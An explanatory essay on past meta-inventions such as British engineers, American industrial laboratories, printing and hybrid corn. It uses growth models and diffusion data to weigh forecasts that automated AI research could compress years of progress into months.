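# What past meta-inventions suggest about how fast automated AI research could accelerate progress

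## What is a meta-invention, and what can it tell us about automated AI research?

A meta-invention is a new method, tool or organisation for making discoveries or inventions. Economists also call this an "invention of a method of invention". Microscopes, universities, industrial research laboratories, hybrid plant breeding and digital computers all qualify, because researchers used them to find or make things that had been out of reach. AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces better AI systems. Some forecasters expect this loop to compress years of progress into months, but this is disputed. No field of research has yet run without people, so the nearest precedents are earlier changes in how people do research, and several of these are documented well enough to debate with figures.

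### Where the idea comes from

In *Science and the Modern World* (1925), the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead ranked "the invention of the method of invention" above every other invention of the nineteenth century, including railways and telegraphs. He wrote that writing took something like a thousand years to develop, and the steam engine about a hundred. When writing became popular, nobody was waiting for the next technology. By the nineteenth century people were, and change had become "quick, conscious, and expected". Whitehead described the new method as a disciplined way to turn scientific ideas into finished products. This takes a period of intense design work, which people had learned to do by attacking one difficulty after another. He gave most of the credit to German universities and technical schools, which trained professionals instead of waiting for the occasional genius. He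 offered no measurements, and by his account the method made turning ideas into products more regular but still required the design work.

In *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957) studied a measurable case, American farmers' adoption of seed produced by crossing inbred lines of maize. He called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing" because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each area. The benefits of such a method therefore arrive in stages, each of which requires new research.

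Darby and Zucker (2010) later took up the phrase in *Grilichesian Breakthroughs*, where they argue that inventions of this kind often drive "metamorphic progress", meaning productivity growth much faster than average. Their examples are double-cross hybridisation for seed corn, recombinant DNA for biotechnology and scanning probe microscopy for nanotechnology. These are good evidence that a new method can lead to a burst of progress, but because all three fields took off, they are poor evidence of how often this happens.

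The idea of a meta-invention has been applied to AI since 2018, when Cockburn, Henderson and Stern suggested in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* that AI might matter more as a general-purpose method of invention than as a way to make the existing economy more efficient. They were referring to deep learning, a branch of AI that trains many-layered neural networks on large data sets. They thought that robots would displace labour without doing much to change how people innovate, and that work on symbolic systems had stalled. Their leading example was Atomwise, a start-up that used neural networks to predict which molecules would be biologically active and therefore promising as drugs. No drug found this way had yet reached the market. Their data on papers and patents from 1990 to 2015 showed a marked shift in research on learning systems towards applications after 2009.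 This is evidence that researchers were adopting the method, but it doesn't show that they were discovering things faster.

### How it differs from other inventions

A single new variety of corn is a product, whereas double-cross hybridisation is a method for making many varieties, and breeders can apply it to other crops as well. The line between a meta-invention and an ordinary research tool is less sharp than this. Many tools only make an existing procedure cheaper or better, as some new laboratory materials do in drug research. According to Cockburn and colleagues, a method of invention changes the "playbook", meaning which problems researchers attempt and how they think about them. Breeders concentrated on better self-fertilisation techniques until they understood hybrid vigour, and then changed their approach. Lenses improved eyesight when used in spectacles, but they opened whole fields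 of inquiry when used in microscopes and telescopes.

Economists have a separate term, *general-purpose technology*, for an invention that is used across many sectors, spawns further innovation in them and keeps improving rapidly itself. The electric motor is a standard example. It reorganised factories, farms and shops, but it is not mainly a research tool. By contrast, the OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered for laboratory work, transformed biomedical research but has no obvious use in aerospace. Digital computing is both a general-purpose technology and a research tool, and Cockburn and colleagues expected deep learning to be both as well. They added that economists poorly understand the dynamics of technologies that combine the two roles.

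In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) call the combination a "general purpose meta-technology" and give the printing press as an example. They stress that general-purpose technologies have needed heavy investment in skills and in reorganising work before their full effect appeared. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson uses a broader term, "meta-innovation", for any new process by which people try things out and spread the better versions.

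### The claim about AI

The fullest recent statement of the claim is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both trying to automate their own research. The paper defines an *intelligence explosion* as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that squeezes years of advances into "months or less". It says that preliminary evidence makes such an explosion possible, but it doesn't predict one.

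Their argument focuses on software because an improved AI system can be used for research almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. In this loop, AI systems that get better and faster at research amount to a larger research workforce, which then builds even better AI systems.

AI research is already partly automated. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

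They also estimate the possible size of the automated workforce. OpenAI's chips can generate roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On one benchmark, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, an estimate the paper says could be off by a factor of ten either way. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI systems would cost no more to run than current ones. In the paper's illustrative model, progress would then become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, provided nothing else slowed it down.

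The paper names four frictions that might limit the acceleration. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Computing power for experiments and data for training may run short. Some tasks may resist automation. And some processes take time, such as training runs that can last three months or more. None of these frictions is unique to AI, which is the main reason to look at earlier cases. The feedback is not new either, since better computer chips already power better tools for designing chips. On this view, AI may differ in the share of the work that machines take over, because each advance in software would speed up a larger part of the research than the one before.

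### Four rungs

The claim that a new method "speeds up research" can have any of four meanings, which are best understood as successive levels.

1. A task gets faster. The *task speed-up* is how many times faster or cheaper one research task becomes.
2. *Research output* rises. Researchers produce more in a given time, whether one counts papers, patents or protein structures.
3. The *rate of progress* rises. Whatever the researchers are trying to improve, such as crop yield or the efficiency of AI software, gets better faster.
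4. Progress keeps accelerating. The rate of progress goes on rising, where it might have stepped up once and stayed there.

A hypothetical laboratory shows how a large speed-up in one research task can produce a much smaller speed-up in progress. The laboratory works on the efficiency of AI software, which is improving at 40 per cent a year. Each project takes ten weeks, four to write code and six to run experiments and interpret them. A new tool then makes writing code ten times faster, which cuts coding to 0.4 weeks and the whole project to 6.4, so the laboratory completes 1.56 times as many projects in the same period. Some of the extra projects overlap with others, so suppose the rate of progress rises only with the square root of the number of projects. The square root of 1.56 is 1.25, so software efficiency now improves at 50 per cent a year.

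The gain on the third rung is real, but it may not last. Suppose the laboratory keeps the same staff and tool while ideas get harder to find, so that every 1 per cent gain in efficiency lowers the rate of progress by half a per cent of its value. With continuous compounding, the rate is back at 40 per cent after a year and still falling. Without the tool, it would have fallen to 33 per cent by then. A better version of the tool would not prevent this decline. Software that wrote the code instantly would save the remaining 0.4 weeks and raise output by less than 7 per cent. To reach the fourth rung, the laboratory would have to use each round of progress to shorten the other six weeks as well.

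*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses models to show that even fully automated research may slow down if ideas get harder to find fast enough, or if some input to the loop runs short. An intelligence explosion therefore does not follow automatically once a machine can design better machines. The mathematician I. J. Good, whom the paper quotes, skipped rungs when he wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. The paper calls the fourth rung *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. A rough calculation in the paper suggests that present feedback is too weak for this, though it appears to be strengthening. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a similar test for recursive self-improvement: the gains must continue along a sequence of systems,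 each of which helps to produce the next.

Researchers use the term "intelligence explosion" in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues mean only that years of progress happen in months, which is a weaker condition and the one at issue in most of the public argument.

### The idea production function

Economists put research effort and progress into a single equation, the *idea production function*. The usual form goes back to the growth economist Charles Jones in 1995:

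dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is how much technology improves per unit of time. A is the level of technology, for instance bushels of corn per acre or the work that AI software gets out of a given chip. L is research effort, by people or by machines that can replace them. The constant δ determines how much a unit of effort achieves at a given level of technology.

The exponent λ captures the loss from duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. In the invented laboratory λ was 0.5, so doubling the effort would increase progress by only 41 per cent. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this loss a "stepping on toes" effect in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to measure these quantities. They attribute it to the difficulty of dividing work among researchers.

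The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of progress, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). When β is zero, constant effort yields constant percentage growth. When β is positive, each advance makes the next equal percentage gain harder, so percentage growth slows if effort stays constant. This was the case in the laboratory, where β was also 0.5. A negative β would mean that discoveries make further discoveries easier.

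A meta-invention raises δ in this equation, since the same people now achieve more. The rate of progress jumps at once, and the jump is permanent if β is zero. If β is above zero, the jump wears off, and the long-run rate of progress depends on how fast research effort grows. Technology stays more advanced than it would otherwise have been but no longer improves any faster, so even a method as important as Whitehead claimed can leave long-run growth unchanged.

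Much of the disagreement about AI and science is over the value of this exponent. Agrawal and colleagues use the older form in their model, with λ = 1 and β = 0, so any lasting improvement in research tools permanently raises growth. The historical evidence does not favour that assumption. Cunningham and colleagues report that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort.

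Full automation would also change a different term in the equation. If AI systems did all the research, and better software meant proportionally more or better AI researchers on the same chips, L would rise along with A. Whether progress accelerates would then depend on the *returns to research effort*, r = λ/β, which is roughly the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. With full automation and no other limits, progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1. The invented laboratory has an r of exactly 1, so it would only progress at a steady rate even if machines did all its work, including the six weeks of experiments.

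None of these quantities is easy to observe. Erdil and colleagues point out that some studies count patents as an input to research and others as an output. They also quote a team of economists who gave up on including the falling price of light among their cases. Electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all helped to lower that price, and the team did not know how to add up the research behind them. For many past meta-inventions, we have much better records of papers and patents than of the rate of progress.

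### What to ask of a past case

No earlier tool automated all of research, so past cases are limited evidence against an AI feedback loop. Someone who expects such a loop can fairly say of any single case that the tool did too little of the work to start one. But AI research is still only partly automated, and the earlier cases remain comparable as long as it depends on people or slow experiments.

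Four questions about each meta-invention follow from the ladder. The first is how much it sped up the task, because without that figure nobody can tell a weak tool from a strong one that something else held back. The second is how soon results followed. The *diffusion lag*, the delay before a method comes into wide use or shows a measurable effect, matters a great deal to anyone who predicts years of progress in months. The third is what stayed slow. A step like the laboratory's six weeks of experiments is a *bottleneck*, and it caps the gain from every improvement elsewhere. The fourth is whether people used the new method to build a better version of it, and whether the next round came sooner than the last.

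## Have new ways of innovating raised the growth rate of the whole economy?

If a new way of innovating matters enough, it should eventually speed up growth in the whole economy. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Robin Hanson argues that this has happened four times and will probably happen again. In his account, ordinary inventions are so numerous, small and unrelated that together they add up to steady growth. The growth rate itself has changed only rarely, and each time by a very large factor.

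### Hanson's four jumps

The four events are natural selection, human culture, farming and industry. Hanson describes the era after each one by how long some quantity took to double.

| Event | What doubled afterwards | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Largest brain size | 30 million years | From zero |
| Culture | Human population | 250,000 years | About 120 times |
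| Farming | Human population | 1,000 years | About 240 times |
| Industry | World output | 15 years | About 60 times |

Each era of steady growth lasted roughly seven to twenty doublings. Hanson assumes that the next change will resemble the earlier ones. Industrial growth should then give way to something faster within about ten more doublings, or 150 years at 15 years per doubling. The new growth would be 60 to 240 times faster, which would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between about three weeks and three months.

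Hanson (1998) had made the same argument more formally two decades earlier, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He fitted two models to 54 estimates of world output going back to 2 million BC. One model adds four exponential curves. The other, which he preferred, blends three curves and lets the change from one to the next be sharp or gradual. He then treated the length of each past era, and the size of each past speed-up, as a sample of what the next would be. The preferred model gave new doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, a narrow range based on only three past values. The sum of four curves, fitted to the same data, gave anything from 18 days to four years. It put the next jump in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on which past era served as the guide. The preferred model's dates included 1976 and 1996, which had already passed.

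In Hanson's account, a faster-growing sector can exist inside the old economy for a long time before it is large enough to determine the overall growth rate. Scientific journals may be a sign of such a sector. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double. The economy later reached roughly the same doubling time as the journals. Hanson calls this weak evidence that organised science drove the industrial-era jump in growth.

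That guess fits Hanson's general view that all four changes did more to improve how innovations spread than how they were created. Reproduction spreads useful genes. Culture let people copy the behaviour of those who were doing well. Farming made populations dense and settled enough for trade, travel and conquest to join them into one network, and science linked distant experts through mathematics and Latin. Hanson is fairly sure of the older cases but says he understands the recent ones less well. A reader of the post objected that creation and spread can't be separated in natural selection or culture, because the copying that spreads variants also produces them.

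The distinction matters for AI because forecasts of an intelligence explosion are mostly about producing ideas faster. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* predicted that an economy of computer-emulated minds would double within weeks or months. His main doubt about that scenario now is that its speed-up did not come from better diffusion.

Hanson also lists sex, language, writing, and electronic computing and communication as plausible meta-innovations that did not change the growth rate when they appeared. He thinks they may have been necessary for a later jump but not enough to cause one. If he is right, we can't reliably predict an innovation's effect on growth from how powerful it seems.

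### A single accelerating curve

The same history can also fit a smooth curve with no jumps in it. The model in Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, needs only two assumptions. Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and an idea costs the same to find however many people go on to use it, so twice as many people means twice the rate of technical progress. And for most of history, population grew only as far as technology could feed it. With A for technology, p for population and g for research productivity per person, this gives

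(dA/dt)/A = g · p

(dp/dt)/p = [g / (1 − α)] · p

where 1 − α is the share of output that goes to land. The equation for technology is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 0, and with the entire population as the research staff. Population then grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so growth keeps speeding up although nobody has found a new way to innovate. Kremer shows that this survives if ideas get harder to find. Even if every invention adds a fixed amount to technology and not a fixed percentage, the growth rate still rises with about the two-thirds power of population.

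In his figures, growth accelerates as population rises, though not in strict proportion to it. Around 10,000 BC the population was 4 million and growing at 0.0045 per cent a year. In AD 1 it was 170 million and growing at 0.056 per cent, and in the 1960s it was 3 billion and growing at 2 per cent. The growth rate therefore rose 12-fold over the first period, while population rose 42-fold, and 36-fold over the second, while population rose 18-fold.

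Kremer also compares regions that lost contact with one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order from largest to smallest. But there are only four regions, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in population.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a similar curve to world output since 10,000 BC. He added random shocks so that events such as a plague or a lucky discovery could push output off the curve. In his preferred estimate, each doubling of the world economy raised its growth rate by about 46 per cent. Most of the historical figures fall near the middle of the range the model predicts from the previous figure. When the model is run forward, output becomes infinite, with a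 median date of 2047. Roodman reads this as a sign that growth may rise a great deal, most plausibly through AI, or that something the model leaves out, such as natural resources, will make the economy collapse. He does not expect output to become infinite.

Earlier extrapolations of this kind have failed. As Roodman recounts, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated in 1960 that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth has been slowing since the 1960s.

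### Why the early data cannot settle it

Hanson's series contains only two estimates from before 10,000 BC: ten thousand people in 2 million BC, and half a million, which he dates to 750,000 BC. Roodman checked the source of the half-million figure and found that the population density and land area given there multiply to 9.65 million, nearly twenty times as many. He wrote to the source's author, who readily supposed that the paper contained an error. Without that figure, the quarter-million-year doubling time is just an average between ten thousand people in 2 million BC and the roughly four million alive when farming began, so it cannot show that growth was steady in between.

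Hanson's series cannot show that language made no difference, because it has a gap of 740,000 years that includes the date Roodman gives for language, 40,000 or 50,000 years ago. Roodman considers language so great a break that he prefers to leave out everything before 10,000 BC.

The figures for the next ten thousand years are not much better. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. On Kremer's numbers, population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,100 years between then and 1500. That acceleration disappears if 255 million people were alive in AD 1 instead of 170 million. Roodman tested his result against errors in the data by shrinking or enlarging all the early figures together, and the median date moved only to 2050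 or 2043. But that test shifts the whole curve in one direction, so it is a weak check for an error at a single date.

Garfinkel concludes that a one-off transition around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration, and that Kremer's model probably overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times. A commenter on his post defends the smooth curve as the simpler explanation. A model with separate jumps has more parameters to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. Hanson's sum of four curves has eight parameters, a level and a growth rate for each curve, while Roodman's model has four. The commenter also points out that people take the jumps seriously mainly because they already think of farming and industry as revolutions, and that this folk history is no more reliable than the population figures. Hanson also already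 knew where the jumps were when he listed innovations that did not change the growth rate, which may have influenced his choices.

More recent data fit neither view well. Roodman's model underpredicts growth during the industrial revolution and overpredicts it from 1960 on, as one would expect if growth had jumped and then levelled off. But the jump was not very sudden. Hanson had to add a curve with a doubling time of 58 years to make the change from farming to industry slow enough, and he could not say what that curve represented.

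His forecasting record is mixed too. When fitted only to data up to 1900, the sum of curves predicted that world output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. When his preferred model was fitted to the full data, it implied that the world economy was speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years, but by Roodman's figures the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

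Three or four events, some of them known only from guesses, are too few to give a useful probability of another. The data do show that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, and there are records of how people invented things during that period and a little before it.

### Printing

World growth shows no break after printing, which came about three centuries before industrialization. In Kremer's table, population grows by 0.19 per cent a year in the fifteenth century, 0.25 per cent in the sixteenth and not at all in the first half of the seventeenth, a time of war in Europe and dynastic collapse in China. But a change that began in a few hundred European towns would be hard to see in a world total.

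*Information technology and economic change* (Dittmar 2011) compares the growth of European cities with and without early printing presses. By 1500, printers had set up presses in some 200 of Europe's thousand or so historic cities. Dittmar used population to measure prosperity because income figures for single cities do not exist, and because cities that prospered in this period generally grew. The cities with early presses had not been growing faster than similar cities beforehand, but they grew considerably faster over the following century. Printers might have picked cities with good prospects, so Dittmar also used distance from Mainz, where printing began, to predict which cities got a press early for reasons unrelated to their prospects, and he still found that early presses were followed by faster growth.

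Later work by Dittmar and Seabold (2017) links city growth to the printing of business education texts in particular. They also find that competition among printers influenced what got printed, using printers' deaths as a source of chance variation in competition. The link to business education looks more like Hanson's diffusion than faster invention, since merchants were learning methods that other merchants already used.

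Dittmar's comparison of cities is good evidence that printing made a place more prosperous than its neighbours, but it does not measure how much faster Europe as a whole grew. Early modern cities grew largely by attracting people from elsewhere, so a city with a press could gain partly at the expense of one without.

### Engineers in Britain

The change in how people invented is much better documented for the industrial revolution itself. Hanlon (2022), in *The Rise of the Engineer*, studied about 11,000 British patents taken out by about 8,300 inventors from 1700 to 1849. In the mid-eighteenth century, most mechanical inventions came from manufacturers improving their own trade. Hardly any patentees were engineers, meaning people for whom design and invention were a large part of the job. The number of engineers grew after 1760, and they contributed to 10 per cent of patents in the first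 decade of the nineteenth century, 20 per cent by the 1840s and nearly 30 per cent by the 1860s.

Engineers patented more than the older types of inventor, averaging 2.07 patents each compared with about 1.5 for all inventors, and their patents covered more kinds of technology. Their patents also seem to have been worth more. From the 1850s, keeping a patent in force beyond its third year cost £50, more than a worker typically earned in a year, and owners let more than four in five lapse. Patents with an engineer among the inventors were 4.6 percentage points more likely to be kept in force.

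The most able inventors may simply have chosen the new profession. To check, Hanlon followed individuals over their careers. Joseph Bramah, for example, patented as a cabinet maker, then as an engine maker, and from 1795 as an engineer. Once inventors began to use the title, they took out about 0.25 more patents a year, a large gain on an average of 0.32. Part of this gain is an artefact, because a person could enter the records as an engineer only by patenting something. Leaving out the year of the change cuts the gain to 0.07, but this understates the effect, so the true figure lies between the two.

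Civil engineering changed at about the same time. From 1600 to 1760, roughly three-quarters of major British projects had a chief who had never run one before. Parliament gave Westminster Bridge, the most expensive of its day, to one such novice. After 1760, the share of projects led by novices fell to about 35 per cent.

In France, engineers also patented more than other inventors, but their share of patents had not risen sharply by 1843, when Hanlon's French data end. The contrast fits the idea that the new profession helped Britain pull ahead, though the two countries differed in many other ways.

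The direct effect on the number of inventions was modest. Engineers produced roughly 40 per cent more patents each than other inventors and held a fifth of all patents in the 1840s, which implies that their extra productivity accounted for only 5 or 6 per cent of the total. This estimate leaves out the higher quality of their patents and the contribution of people who would not have invented anything if they couldn't make a living from it.

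Hanlon's growth model is mostly about specialist inventors. At first, workers stumble on improvements while they make things. Knowledge builds up slowly until full-time invention pays, provided that inventors can protect their ideas and acquire the necessary skills cheaply enough. Specialists then appear, invention speeds up, and the economy moves to a faster growth path. Growth on that path is steady, so the model goes no higher than the third rung of the ladder.

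Hanlon built the model on a 1990 framework by the economist Paul Romer that sets β to zero, which is why faster growth lasts in the model. The patents are strong evidence that the method of invention changed when growth did, but they cannot show that this change kept growth high.

### Laboratories in America

American invention remained a craft for another century. In 1885 the head of the patent department at American Bell, the telephone company, advised his managers that it "never will pay commercially, to keep an establishment of professional inventors". German dye makers such as BASF and Hoechst already had research laboratories. General Electric set one up in 1900. The First World War then led American firms to take up organised research in large numbers by cutting off German chemicals and dyes.

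*Inventing Modern Invention* (Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues 2024, since published in *Research Policy*) measured the results using 1.6 million patents, compiled from half a million scanned pages of official yearbooks. It matched the inventors to the census and the firms to surveys of corporate research. The old system gave way abruptly in the early 1920s. Inventors who worked together had often been relatives, but now they were colleagues. Firms and laboratories account for almost all of the growth in teamwork between 1920 and 1945. Patents that combined technologies in radically new ways became much more common, and laboratory teams produced more than their share of them.

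By 1945 engineers were 0.7 per cent of the American population and produced 25 per cent of patents, according to Complexity Science Hub's *Industrial Research Labs Were Invented in Europe*. So the new system changed who invented and how within about twenty years of taking hold. It also included fewer women and immigrants than the old one, so some of the inventors it gained may have replaced others it shut out.

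The evidence so far concerns research output, the second rung. New combinations of technologies do not necessarily make the economy more productive, and Hartog and colleagues do not estimate the effect on growth. They cite a conjecture by Arora and colleagues that the rise and fall of corporate laboratories partly explains why American labour productivity grew faster between 1920 and 1970 and then slowed. But large firms, mass secondary education and an integrated national market were also developing in those decades, and would have helped productivity even without the laboratories.

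### Why American growth stayed near 2 per cent

Charles Jones, who devised the usual form of the idea production function, writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that American growth has been stable at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. That period includes electricity, the industrial laboratory and the computer.

Roodman finds this steadiness odd for a different reason. Growth models easily produce acceleration, but they usually produce steady growth only when it is built in as an assumption. A steadily growing population, which supplies ever more researchers, would be the most natural explanation, but American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s while income per person kept growing as before.

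A flat growth rate is compatible with two explanations. Meta-inventions may have done little for growth. Laboratories changed who invented and with whom, but Americans might have grown richer at much the same pace without them. Alternatively, growth might have slowed without new methods of invention because ideas were getting harder to find, and each new method arrived in time to offset the slowdown.

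The idea production function gives some sense of how large an effect could go unnoticed when growth looks flat. Suppose growth is steady at 2 per cent, β is 1, and a new method immediately doubles the productivity of research. Growth jumps to 4 per cent, and the extra growth takes about 20 years to halve. If β is 3, so that ideas get harder to find much faster, the extra growth halves in 7 years. The economy ends up permanently richer in both cases, by a factor of 2 if β is 1 and 1.26 if β is 3.

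Real methods spread gradually, which lowers the peak in growth. If the same doubling took 50 years, growth would peak at about 3 per cent with β at 1, and at about 2.5 per cent with β at 3. Wars and slumps could easily hide a rise of half a point, but a full point sustained for decades would be hard to miss unless a slowdown from some other cause cancelled it. So the steady growth record is consistent with powerful meta-inventions mainly if ideas quickly get harder to find.

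Some economists doubt that the underlying trend is constant percentage growth. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity, meaning output per unit of combined labour and capital, tends to rise by constant amounts. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds the same across countries and periods, and that professional forecasts also follow this pattern. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 per cent at first but by only 1 per cent once it reaches 200. The yearly gain has to increase from time to time to keep the growth rate from falling.

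Philippon dates such increases to around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The increase around 1830 came while engineers were coming to dominate British invention, and the one around 1930 came soon after laboratories began to spread quickly in America. This timing is roughly what one would expect if new methods of inventing had offset a slowdown. But railways were also new in 1830, and American factories had largely switched to electric power by 1930, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether the increases came from better ways of inventing or from unusually good inventions.

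Figures for total research effort would not settle the matter either. If effort rose many times over while growth stayed flat, ideas did get harder to find, but the additional researchers could have kept growth up without any better method. A better test would track productivity in industries that adopted laboratories at different times, much as Dittmar followed cities. If laboratories offset a slowdown, industries that built them in the 1920s should have kept up their productivity growth while similar industries without them fell behind. The two groups should have grown at similar rates if laboratories did little. The comparison would have to account for ideas spreading between industries, which would hide a real effect, and for laboratories hiring inventors away from other industries, which would exaggerate it.

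The decline of the corporate laboratory allows another test. According to the Complexity Science Hub, teams inside firms produced fewer novel combinations after the 1970s than teams working on their own. If laboratories had been holding growth up, productivity should have slowed most in the industries that relied on them and then cut them back.

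## How long have new research methods taken to spread and pay off?

We can use growth records to test a new method only if we know roughly when its effects were due. Three delays come before those effects. The *development delay* runs from the method's discovery to its first usable results. The *adoption delay* runs from then until most of the people who could benefit are using those results. The *payoff delay* runs from use to a measurable gain. The delays add up, so AI can compress years of progress into months only if all three are short.

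Hybrid corn is the best-documented past case, because American agricultural statisticians published annual figures for the share of each state's corn acreage planted with hybrid seed.

### From method to seed

In 1908, George Shull proposed growing corn from crosses between inbred lines. Corn plants normally pollinate one another at random. To create an inbred line, a breeder instead makes plants pollinate themselves for four or more years and discards the poor offspring. The resulting lines are feeble, but crossing two unrelated lines restores their vigour, and some crosses yield more than any ordinary variety. According to Griliches, the proposal had no practical result at first because the crossed seed grew on one of the feeble inbred parents, which made it scarce and expensive, and because the kernels did not suit planting machines.

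Donald Jones, at the Connecticut experiment station, developed the *double cross* for producing hybrid corn seed in 1918. A breeder starts with four inbred lines and crosses A with B, and C with D. The breeder then crosses the two sets of vigorous offspring with each other and sells the resulting seed, which is plentiful and cheap because vigorous plants bear it. Much of the vigour is lost in the next generation, so farmers have to buy new seed every year, which gave seed companies a reason to invest.

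The double cross still needed good inbred lines, which took years to breed and test. In 1925 Henry A. Wallace wrote that nobody had inbred seed for sale, but he correctly predicted a revolution within 10 or 15 years. The next year he founded the first company devoted to hybrid seed corn, which had no hybrid that lasted more than a few years until 1931. The Iowa and Indiana experiment stations first supplied farmers with commercial quantities of seed in 1933, 15 years after Jones's solution and 25 years after Shull's proposal.

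Those hybrids suited the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region around Iowa and Illinois. A hybrid needs a growing season of a particular length, so it often does well to the east or west of its home but less often to the north or south. The Southeast also had insects and diseases that Corn Belt breeders had not faced. Breeders therefore had to repeat much of the work for each region, and good hybrids began to appear in the South only in the mid-1940s. Most of the wait was for breeders to develop suitable hybrids. Once hybrids clearly beat the local corn in official trials, they took only about two more years on average to reach a tenth of their eventual acreage.

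### Iowa and Alabama

Griliches summarised the spread of hybrid seed in 31 states with an S-shaped curve called the logistic:

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids in year t, and K is the *ceiling*, the share at which P levels off. The *speed*, b, determines how steeply the curve climbs, and a shifts the whole curve earlier or later. Growth is proportional to both P and the distance left to the ceiling, so it starts slowly, peaks when P is halfway to the ceiling, and then slows. Because the curve has no exact beginning, Griliches dated the *start* to the year when hybrids reached 10 per cent of their ceiling.

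Iowa farmers planted 6 per cent of their corn acreage with hybrids in 1935 and 90 per cent in 1940. The fitted curve for Iowa starts around the beginning of 1936 and levels off at a ceiling of 100 per cent. Alabama's starts near the end of 1947 and levels off at 80 per cent. On these curves, hybrids took 4.3 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling in Iowa and 8.6 years in Alabama.

By this measure, Alabama completed its transition about 16 and a half years after Iowa, and just over 12 of those years came from its late start. Its farmers were slower to adopt hybrids, but for most of the period no suitable hybrid was available to them.

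### Why profit mattered

*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) attributes all three features of the curve to expected profit. Seed companies entered the areas with the largest markets first, so the business took off in Iowa even though Jones had made his discovery in Connecticut. Entering an area cost less if hybrids from neighboring areas grew well there or if a public experiment station had already done some of the breeding. Selling was also cheaper in the Corn Belt, where salesmen called on individual farmers. Such visits cost too much in the South, where farms were small and scattered.

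Farmers also switched faster where hybrids were more profitable. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 per cent more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, which meant 7.5 to 10 extra bushels on an acre that had yielded 50 bushels, but only 3 or 4 on an acre that had yielded 20. Even so, almost none of the farmers planted only hybrids the first time, because they doubted the claims and could test them only once a year. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, the share of corn planted with hybrids levelled off at 30 to 60 per cent, because hybrid seed was not profitable on the poorer land.

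The pattern is convincing, but the measurements behind it are messier than the explanation suggests. When Griliches tried to separate the influences on the start date statistically, they overlapped so much that he never found more than one significant effect at a time. He got clearer results by averaging all the districts that started in the same year, but averaging also hides exceptions. He acknowledged that farmers in poor corn country were usually poor themselves, which makes it hard to separate the effect of low profit from that of poverty. Western Kansas was a useful exception because its farmers adopted slowly even though they were not poor.

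In his introduction to *R&D and Productivity*, Griliches (1998) later wrote that he had never been entirely happy with the curve because it treats the passage of time as the cause of adoption. He had also tried a model in which better hybrids and cheaper seed drove adoption. The difference matters for forecasting because, if improvement drives adoption, the curve will stall when the product stops getting better.

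### What happened to yields

*Historical Corn Grain Yields in the U.S.*, by Purdue University agronomist Bob Nielsen, tracks the national average. Yields stayed near 26 bushels an acre from 1866 to about 1936, then rose by about 0.8 bushels a year from 1937 to 1955, as hybrids spread. Since the mid-1950s they have risen by about 1.9 bushels a year.

The delay between adopting hybrid seed and benefiting from it was very short. A farmer who planted it in spring had a bigger crop by autumn, and the national average yield began to rise as soon as adoption did.

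The switch to hybrids explains only about a third of the rise in yields by 1955. An advantage of 15 to 20 per cent on 26 bushels is 4 or 5 bushels, while the country gained about 14. The rest came from later, better hybrids and from changes in farming. Nitrogen fertiliser, pesticides and machinery also contributed much to the faster gains after 1955. Yields kept rising after the switch because breeding continued to produce improvements.

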